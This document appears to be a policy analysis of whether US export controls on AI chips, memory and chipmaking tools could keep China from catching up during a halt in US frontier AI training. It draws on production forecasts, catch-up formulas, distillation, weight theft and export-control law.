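### Memory, packaging and software

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US controls took effect. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

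After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will increase its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

Recent reports suggest that CXMT may be behind this schedule. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November, although Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer. In early December, Huawei asked prospective 960DT customers to supply their own HBM. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) adds that Huawei researchers will present a custom memory design in February. A design presented at a conference may still be years from mass production.

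Huawei has avoided part of the shortage by making a version of the 950 with slower, more plentiful memory. This version, the 950PR, is best at processing a user's prompt before a model starts to answer. It would be a poor choice for training a frontier model, but it could take over other work from Nvidia chips that are better for training, freeing them for that use.

TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, among the technologies in short supply in China. Epoch AI, however, considers packaging a relative strength for China because Chinese companies have done it for foreign chipmakers for decades. Both could be true, since experienced companies may still lack capacity for the most difficult packages. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies to compensate for SMIC's older process, but the first Ascend chip built this way is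 not due until 2030.

Software is a greater obstacle to training models than to running them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. It now runs its V4 model on Ascend chips. In a halt, more Chinese developers would have to train on Huawei's chips, and their work would probably improve the software.

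Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its newest system links 8,192 chips, with the combined peak speed of about 4,100 H100s. A developer would need nine of these systems to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days if it used them as efficiently as Nvidia chips, or 18 at half that efficiency.

### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Estimates of Chinese output differ several-fold, partly because they include different chips. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, according to the Hudson Institute. If one B300 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, at most half of Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI's total includes 750,000 chips with slow memory and 430,000 older 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory amount to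 only about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

王 (2026), an analyst at the Chinese brokerage BOCOM International, is much more optimistic about 2027. The base case in *科技行业* is 5 million Chinese AI chips, assuming that advanced factory capacity grows and domestic memory improves. The Council on Foreign Relations deliberately assumed a generous 4 million Huawei chips and concluded that Huawei would still fall far short of Nvidia.

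Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of AI chips with Chinese HBM to reach almost 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If output grows by the same percentage each year from 120,000 in 2026, it will be about 340,000 in 2027. In the table, chips made in 2027 are assumed to be worth between half an H100, like the 950, and one H100, like the planned 960.

| Estimate | Year | Chips counted | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
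|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2026 | All Huawei | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | Huawei | Not given | 155,000–400,000 |
| Interpolated from Epoch AI | 2027 | Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 340,000–680,000 | 340,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, generous case | 2027 | Huawei | 4 million | 2–4 million |
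| 王 | 2027 | All Chinese designers | 5 million | 2.5–5 million |

Some reports count dies instead of chips, which makes output look larger. Huawei planned to make as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, that would make up to 800,000 chips.

Several of the forecasts may also share evidence. Huawei does not publish detailed production figures, and Epoch AI takes the Huawei volumes in its separate chip sales database from other analysts. For training during a halt, the estimates limited to Chinese HBM are the best guide, while the higher ones are more relevant to running models and generating data for reinforcement learning.

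### Controls on tools, memory and foundries

The US government can slow Chinese production by withholding what the factories need, but most of the suppliers are in allied countries.

| Control | What it restricts | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML's most advanced machines | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Tools for etching, depositing and inspecting layers | Japan and the Netherlands, besides US toolmakers |
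| HBM | Memory stacks sold separately from AI chips | South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung are based |
| Foundry due diligence | Advanced chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers | Taiwan and South Korea |

The United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, but Japan and the Netherlands did not follow until the next summer and autumn, so Chinese companies could still buy many Japanese and Dutch tools for several months. The controls still have gaps. Epoch AI found that US rules cover Lam Research's tools for etching the vertical connections in stacked chips, but that Japan's Tokyo Electron can still sell competing tools to China. Companies in Austria and the Netherlands can also sell China the machines that bond stacked wafers and dies.

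The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since December 2024. It can apply the controls to Korean-made memory through the foreign direct product rule, but it relies on the manufacturers to know where their distributors send it. China has asked the United States to loosen these limits, which suggests that they are hurting China.

HBM is also more efficient to smuggle than finished chips. At Epoch AI's deliberately low price of $15 a gigabyte, the 96 gigabytes in an Ascend 950DT cost $1,440. Huawei needs two such chips to match one H100, so about $2,900 of smuggled memory could support one H100-equivalent if SMIC had processors to spare. A licensed H200 costs roughly ten times as much. During a full stop in the United States, Nvidia might order less HBM. It bought about half the world's supply in 2026, so smaller orders could leave distributors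 with memory to sell.

Chinese companies can also try to obtain chips from foreign foundries through intermediaries. Huawei got about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers this way in 2024, according to Epoch AI. To address this route, BIS's foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 told foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip. They could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved or authorised the designer, or if certain companies in the supply chain confirmed that the chip had too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor.

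The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers that lack approval or authorisation. According to Morrison Foerster, the options now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A Chinese designer will therefore find it harder to get a foreign foundry to make its chips. This would matter more in a halt, because TSMC might have spare capacity and Chinese designers would be eager to buy it.

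A bill called the MATCH Act would go further by stopping ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China. This would put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A ban on sales would mainly limit new factories, while a ban on servicing could reduce output from existing ones. A servicing ban is therefore one of the few equipment controls that might have an effect within a year, but the size of that effect is uncertain because SMIC's engineers would try to maintain the machines themselves.

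The Dutch government has rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and economic risks (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It considers such control over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Dutch members of parliament have also written to Congress, arguing that the bill could weaken the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). By 8 December, Congress seemed likely to leave the bill until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

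### Rhodium Group's scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group has estimated how US policy and Chinese production together would affect the compute gap. It measures the gap by dividing the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

In its strict scenario, Washington ends H200 licences and enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access. In its transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent US chips through large American cloud providers. Both scenarios assume that Washington closes the smuggling routes and stops unregulated rentals.

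| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese production | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, instead of 6 | 17 times | 5 times |
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |

In 2027, the gap between the US and China depends mostly on US policy. By 2030, Chinese production can matter just as much, so strict enforcement with fast Chinese production leaves the same gap as a transactional policy with slow production. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will probably follow neither policy consistently, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.

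China's compute can grow even as its gap with the United States widens. Suppose installed US compute triples between 2027 and 2030. Under strict enforcement, if Chinese chip production grew slowly, the gap would widen from 12-fold to 17-fold, but Chinese compute would still about double (3 × 12 ÷ 17 ≈ 2.1). If production grew fast, Chinese compute would increase about sevenfold. A 17-fold gap would therefore matter more under a speed limit than in a full stop.

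### Do controls speed up self-reliance?

Jensen Huang argues that tighter controls push China to develop its own chips, and that selling it American ones would keep it dependent. Some Chinese analysts agree. One of those quoted by Tao says Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle many of the tasks companies wanted the H200 for.

TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910 in 2019. After US restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making a slightly better version there, according to ITIF (2025). The Asia Society concludes that restrictions accelerated Chinese investment and workarounds. Controls also protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition, which gives Huawei guaranteed customers and revenue. Analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90 per cent of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply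 90% of the country's domestic market*.

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the AI chip controls of 2022. CXMT, on which Huawei's memory supply now depends, was founded in 2016. The first national chip investment fund, set up in 2014, had about 139 billion yuan. The second, in 2019, had 204 billion (47 per cent more), and the third, in 2024, had 344 billion (69 per cent more than the second). The increase after 2022 is consistent with controls encouraging investment, but the funds were already growing. The 2019 increase is less clear evidence of whether controls had an effect, because Washington had already restricted sales to Huawei by then.

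Beijing held back most imports of the H200 even after Washington had licensed the chip, which is stronger evidence against Huang. More generous licensing might therefore give Chinese developers extra compute without making Beijing give up its plans.

Output has grown quickly since 2022. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, and Epoch AI's estimates are 800,000 for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026. Much of the growth came from TSMC processors and Korean memory, so it overstates China's progress towards self-reliance. The chips that Huawei can make without foreign high-bandwidth memory are either few or poorly suited to training. Moving production to the mainland took years and gave Huawei only a slightly better chip, while Nvidia's chips improved much more.

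Refusing to sell Nvidia chips to China encourages Chinese production by increasing demand for Huawei's chips, while refusing to sell lithography machines and HBM makes it harder for Huawei to meet that demand. ICLE, a US research centre, notes that some sceptics of chip controls want stricter equipment controls for this reason. Tao quotes a Chinese analyst, Xiang Ligang, who calls the most advanced lithography machines a remaining bottleneck.

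The evidence so far suggests that the controls have strengthened China's motive to make its own chips but reduced what it can produce in the near term. They could still backfire in the long run. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks China will eventually win because of the restrictions, "unless AI does something in the short-term" (quoted by ICLE). A long halt would strengthen his objection, because it would postpone whatever US developers might have achieved in the short term.

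### How long a halt would have to last

New factories would add little to China's chip supply during a six-month halt. Epoch AI assumes five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, so most chips delivered during the halt would come from wafers started before it began. If Chinese designers depended on domestic HBM, they would probably add no more than about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of 2027 to an existing stock of about 2 million.

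Production would become important during the second year. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei receives about 70 per cent of China's HBM. If other designers use their share as well as Huawei does, China could produce about 470,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 and 1.4 million in 2028. The two years' output would nearly double the present stock. The 2027 output alone would more than replace the 180,000 H100-equivalents lost to a 9 per cent annual failure rate.

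If CXMT is a year behind schedule, the stock would take about a year longer to double. If Huawei smuggles in large amounts of HBM or Wang's forecast is right, the stock could double in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case, Huawei alone could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, six to nine times China's current stock. A halt lasting until then could not rely on a Chinese chip shortage.

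Equipment controls would have to start well before a long halt, because a machine delivered today can make chips for many years. HBM controls work faster, since each new chip needs its own memory. If Washington started negotiating with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea only once a halt began, China could stock up in the meantime, as it did with HBM in 2024.

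## How far less compute slows a foreign developer

A chip shortage protects a halt only through the time it costs developers abroad. Suppose the leading US developers are L months ahead when they stop, and a foreign follower then advances at a fraction s of their former pace. The follower draws level after:

Catch-up time = L ÷ s

Under a speed limit, US developers keep moving at some fraction p of their former pace, so the follower gains on them more slowly:

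Catch-up time under a speed limit = L ÷ (s − p)

If s is no greater than p, the follower never catches up. The table assumes a six-month lead and a speed limit that slows US developers to a quarter of their former pace.

| Follower's pace (s) | Full stop | Speed limit (p = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 0.25 | 24 months | Never |

To protect a three-year stop, controls would have to keep s, the follower's speed as a fraction of the leader's earlier pace, at or below one sixth. The AI Futures Project estimates a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year, which implies a value between one third and two thirds. Analysts can measure the lead, but nobody has yet observed how fast a follower moves once the leader has stopped.

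### The size of the US lead

Comparisons of released models suggest a lead of three to four months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes the score of the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and finds when a closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete and puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones.

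These figures leave out companies' unreleased models. In December, Anthropic published scores for its internal models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the strongest scored 186.3, while Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, scored 179.4. Anthropic's internal models had gained 10.5 points between August and November, so the 6.9-point difference represents about two months of work. Adding this to Raschka's three months gives a lead of about five months.

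Chinese companies may have better unreleased models too, which would shorten the US lead. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, says they seem to be moving towards keeping their best models closed. It estimates that the US leads by "at least several months".

Six months is a reasonable working figure. It is the middle of the AI Futures Project's range and the low end of Amodei's range of six to twelve months. If it is off by two months either way, the catch-up time changes by a third, which matters less than the uncertainty about s.

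### How Chinese developers have kept up so far

While US developers were still advancing, Chinese developers moved at least as fast. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. The lag shrank by about two months over 21 months, which implies that s was about 1.1. Mozilla's figures imply that s was 1.4, because the task length that open models can handle doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

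Neither number is a clean comparison of the two countries. Some open models are American, and the best of those, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warn against judging models from different years by one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of its time. They still consider the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

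Chinese companies have only a small fraction of US compute, yet they are less far behind than they would be if compute alone determined the pace of progress. They may need less compute than people assume. They may also take a great deal from the leading US developers, and a halt would partly stop that.

DeepSeek's V3 model is the best-known evidence that a developer can manage with less compute. The company's published figures imply that training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Five months earlier, Meta had used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much, for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which V3 outperformed on most benchmarks. But Llama was easy to beat on efficiency, since many researchers think Meta used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, was a sensation in January 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used it for economically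 valuable work.

Anthropic instead argues that Chinese models are close behind because of smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. It cites claims by US officials and in press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned US chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, but it also quotes a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that saves Chinese companies from building their own data pipelines.

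### Tencent's delayed model

Tencent provides the most direct evidence that a chip shortage is slowing a Chinese developer. In August 2026, Dowson Tong, who runs the company's cloud business, wrote in an internal publication that a severe shortage of compute had slowed model training and product development, according to 每经网's *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑* (2026).

In November, news emerged that Tencent had lost its largest overseas rental contract, a five-year deal with Oracle for about 100,000 high-end AI chips. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, that is nearly three times as many as a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs. 財經's *【晶片困局】據報內地企業獲取海外AI晶片算力再受阻* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that US officials had raised concerns with Oracle. Chinese officials had also asked Tencent to support domestic chipmakers, so US pressure may not have been the only cause.

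On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that limits on both rented and owned compute would inevitably affect training. He said the next version of the company's Hunyuan model might take longer, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). Lau also said that Tencent was using compute more efficiently every year. According to the summary in 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026), he thinks US restrictions will slow AI but Chinese suppliers will catch up.

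Tencent's statements show that compute is a constraint, but give little indication of how large it is. Tong was answering criticism that Tencent had been slow in AI, and a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for that. Lau gave no date for the next model. If a model that would have taken six months took nine, Tencent's s would be two thirds, but nobody outside the company knows whether the delay will be weeks or a year. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models Without Chasing Benchmarks* reports that, despite this constraint, Tencent's researchers still plan a much bigger successor to Hy4, which they released in November.

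Orders for new chips suggest the shortage extends beyond Tencent. Now 財經 relays a Bloomberg report that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies ordered about six million RTX Pro 5500 chips, one of the few Nvidia products they can still buy. They expect to receive about 1 per cent of these in the next four months. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) reports that the latest restrictions could slow Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to Tao, CNBC expects the gap between US and Chinese models to widen through 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results came too early to test these forecasts.

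### Algorithms that need less compute

A developer short of chips can also wait for better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks from different years on a single scale. It then compares each model's position with its training compute to distinguish the effect of better software from that of more compute. Epoch AI's summary of the same title reports that each year, developers need about six times less training compute to reach the same capability.

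If a follower achieves that rate, better methods will make up for a given compute gap after:

Months = 12 × ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

Rhodium Group estimates a 12-fold gap in 2027 under strict enforcement, which would take about 17 months to offset. If Chinese chip production grows fast, it projects a 5-fold gap in 2030, which would take about 11 months to offset. These delays are an alternative to the L ÷ s estimate and shouldn't be added to it, because both count the same shortage.

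Other researchers have found very different rates. An earlier paper by Ho and colleagues found a threefold gain each year between 2012 and 2023, counting only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly gain of 16 to 60 times for 2023 to 2025. It fits a trend line to the models that had used the least compute so far to reach a given capability, and it also counts the training that follows pretraining.

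| Yearly efficiency gain | Months to offset a 5-fold gap | Months to offset a 12-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 18 | 27 |
| 6 times | 11 | 17 |
| 16 times | 7 | 11 |
| 60 times | 5 | 7 |

MIRI's range is closer to the follower's situation, because it measures how much less compute later developers need to repeat what someone has already done. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both used far more compute than better methods would have needed, so later models could easily improve on their efficiency. The commenter expects that without those two models, the method would give results similar to those of earlier work.

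The sixfold rate may also be out of date. According to 凤凰网, the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026 than before. General capability scores have not accelerated as much. If the faster fall comes from better methods, the follower would have to learn or rediscover them to benefit.

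The calculation depends most on the assumption that the follower can sustain the full sixfold yearly improvement alone. That gain came from an entire industry, much of it from companies that a halt would stop. A follower that managed a third of that rate would need about four years, instead of 17 months, to offset a 12-fold gap. Growth in its chip supply would shorten the delay. If its compute doubled every year while methods improved sixfold, it would close a 12-fold gap in one year.

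The calculation also treats a country's total compute as if all of it went into training. Parrack's ratio between leading companies is only about 3.5 to 1, which a sixfold annual rate would offset in about eight months. And if the model the follower wants to match took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, China already has enough chips for the run, and the shortage would instead slow the experiments that come before it.

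### Whether better algorithms need large compute

Anthropic has argued both that compute decides the race and that algorithms matter more. In May 2026, it wrote that most gains in AI capability had historically come from using more compute, and described algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from better algorithms. According to 凤凰网, he thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP for any single run.

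The two statements are compatible if researchers need a lot of compute to discover the algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. On this view, chip controls would do little to stop the final training run but could slow the research needed for it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation that gives a rough idea of how much:

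Pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a follower had as much research labour as the US leader but a twelfth of the compute, its pace would be (1/12)^0.45, or about 0.33, times the leader's. It would need about 18 months to make up a six-month lead. With a sixfold shortage, its pace would be 0.45 times the leader's and it would need about 13 months. With Parrack's 3.5-fold difference between companies, the figures would be 0.57 and 11 months. The exponents are assumptions. The equation also leaves out gains from running existing methods on more chips, so the follower's real pace could be slower if controls froze its chip supply.

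Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect compute to matter even more. They study the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete reliably. In their model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so slower growth in compute slows growth in the time horizon proportionally. A follower with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop improving. However, the result describes a developer making its own discoveries, and a follower can copy some of the leader's discoveries instead.

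Some methods also work better at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A foreign developer limited to small experiments might see little gain from such a technique and discard it. It would also benefit less from the technique if it had only enough compute for smaller runs.

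In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested public methods and data from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, ten million times smaller than 10^26. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. This is well below the sixfold estimate. The gap would fit with many improvements helping only in large runs, but the tests also leave out companies' secret methods and everything after pretraining. The large gains from data weaken chip controls, because a follower can download a better public dataset without importing anything.

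Developers can also improve a model greatly after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. A Chinese developer could do the same with a modest pretrained model.

### What the follower loses when the leader stops

Distillation lets a follower benefit from the leader's compute as well as its own. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect US models' answers. They could still do this during a halt, but the models on sale would no longer improve. Distillation could therefore help a follower approach the level of those models but would be much less useful for surpassing it.

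The strongest internal models would remain out of reach unless the companies released them. Suppose that a follower is four months behind the best released US model and another two months behind the best internal one. With distillation it might cover the first four months at full pace, then slow to a quarter of that pace:

4 ÷ 1 + 2 ÷ 0.25 = 12 months

Without distillation, the developer would move at quarter speed throughout and need 24 months. On these assumptions, cutting off access to US models would add a year to the protection that chip controls provide. A cutoff would conflict with the AI Futures Project's plan for halted companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which would give distillers more model output to collect unless the companies could identify them.

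The White House science office has published a memo on distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill on it. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal. It says chip controls would also help, because a company needs a certain amount of compute to distil a model effectively.

A halt could also cut foreign developers off from a source of ideas. US companies would have fewer new results to publish, and they already keep much of their work secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". But researchers outside the United States would continue to publish, and staff from halted companies could take what they know to foreign employers.

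The follower would keep the important advantage of knowing what is possible. Every developer knows from Kaplan's disclosure that a frontier model can be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If a Chinese company's own run of that size produced a weaker model, the company would know that its methods or data were at fault and could justify spending more to find the problem. Once it passed the level at which the Americans had stopped, it would lose that guidance and have to test more ideas that fail. Its progress might then slow, but the controls would already have failed to protect the halt.

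### Stolen weights

A follower that steals a model's weights does not have to train the model, so L falls to zero on the day of the theft, whatever the value of s. The follower needs only a small cluster to run the model and can start improving it immediately. If it stole a pretrained model, it could add its own reinforcement learning, which is how OpenAI got from GPT-4o's level to o3's with hardly any change in pretraining loss. Chip controls would limit how much of this training it could do and how many copies it could run.

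A halt would make theft more rewarding, because a stolen model would take longer to become obsolete. In a three-year halt, spies would have three years to copy the same files. But companies that had stopped training could move engineers to security work. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is already doing some of this, using the delay to its next model's pretraining to work on protecting weights and on alignment. A law that imposed a halt could set minimum security standards, which would need to apply from the first day.

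### AI that does the research

The catch-up formula assumes that the follower's pace stays constant, but the pace could rise throughout the halt if AI models take over research. According to Tadepalli, METR estimates that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, reasoning that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more compute for experiments, so part of the acceleration must come from the extra chips. If Tadepalli is right, denying a follower research compute would slow it even when AI did much of the work.

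Under the same equation, AI could make up for the shortage of compute. A follower with a twelfth of the leader's former compute would match the leader's former pace if it had about eight times the research labour. Hiring people could not supply that much labour, but AI agents might. Running the agents would also use chips, and testing their ideas would take more of the same scarce compute. Chinese companies could use their own models or rent access to American ones, and Anthropic says they already use American models for research.

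Suppose the follower's pace as a fraction of the leader's former pace, s, starts at 0.25 and doubles every six months. The follower would make up 1.5 months of a six-month US lead in the first half-year and 3 months in the second. It would then match the leader's former pace and make up the last 1.5 months in six more weeks. The lead would last 13.5 months, compared with 24 if s stayed at 0.25.

In the extreme case, which researchers call a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems would keep improving their successors without additional hardware. Whitfill and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, so their result isn't evidence against it. Davidson thinks the need for large-scale tests would slow such an explosion only slightly, though he wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question. If he is right, a follower might need only enough chips to start the process,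 and China already has about 2 million H100-equivalents.

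## Using the controls for a halt: law, allies and retaliation

Congress wrote the export control laws mainly to keep useful goods away from hostile armies and weapons programmes. Supporters of a halt have a wider concern, because they think a sufficiently capable model would be dangerous whoever built it, even a company in Paris with no military customers. BIS can already block most sales of advanced chips to Chinese developers, but blocking sales to the Paris company would test the limits of US law and strain relations with allies.

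### What the Export Control Reform Act permits

The chip rules get their legal authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, allows export controls only to the extent necessary for certain purposes. The government may restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm US national security. It may also restrict goods to "further significantly the foreign policy" of the United States or to fulfil its declared international obligations.

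The Act then lists narrower purposes. The table gives a rough judgment of how well the relevant ones would justify denying chips to a Chinese developer and to a French one during a halt.

| Purpose in the Act | Chinese developer | French developer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping goods out of military programmes that could threaten the US or its allies | Strong | Weak |
| Preserving US military superiority | Strong | Weak |
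| Preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction | Arguable, if the model could help design them | Arguable, on the same ground |
| Preventing deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure | Arguable | Weak |
| Carrying out US foreign policy | Strong | Strong only if a worldwide halt is US policy |
| Carrying out international agreements | Strong once an agreement exists | Strong once an agreement exists |

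So far, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has relied on the military purposes. In its November 2026 rule, BIS justified the limits on remote access by pointing to models that could help develop weapons, support cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. In all these cases, someone uses the model to do harm. Supporters of a halt also want to prevent accidents in which a developer loses control of a model. The infrastructure purpose doesn't cover such accidents, because it applies only to activities undertaken "specifically to cause" disruption.

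Foreign policy is therefore the best ground for denying chips to allies. A president could declare that stopping frontier training everywhere is US policy, but the case would be stronger if Congress put that policy into law.

A clause on American leadership is a harder legal obstacle. The Act makes it US policy to stay ahead in science, technology and manufacturing, and directs officials to apply controls without damaging that lead. Officials may use their powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the statement of policy. Nvidia could argue that a ban on sales to France fails this test because an American company would lose customers. The government could reply that denying chips to foreign developers keeps the United States ahead while its own developers are halted. That argument is good when applied to China but weaker when applied to a French developer that is far behind.

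The Act also states that unilateral controls work less well on goods that buyers can easily get elsewhere, and the U.S. Code requires a process for assessing foreign alternatives. These provisions currently help the government, because no other country exports comparable chips in large numbers. They would help less in a halt lasting until 2030 if Huawei's output grew as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic case.

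The AI Diffusion Rule required licences worldwide under the same Act, but BIS never enforced it, so it produced no court precedent. A company that sued over a halt would also find it hard to win, because the Act exempts export control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging government agencies. The company would have to argue that BIS exceeded its powers under the Act or violated the Constitution.

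These controls would not stop American developers. The Act gives BIS no power over a company that trains a model in California on chips it already owns, because nothing is exported. A domestic halt would need its own law, which Congress could also use to settle the doubts about extending the halt abroad.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The government has already used export controls to take American models off the market. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its most advanced models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), based on a copy that Bloomberg saw, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

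The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide.

The government never published a full explanation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and also present in other models.

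On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order to let listed partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. He told Anthropic that its talks with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

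Lawyers call this kind of order an "is-informed" letter, because it informs one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly uses such letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, often before it issues a public rule. The 2025 letter about Nvidia's H20 was another example. But a letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

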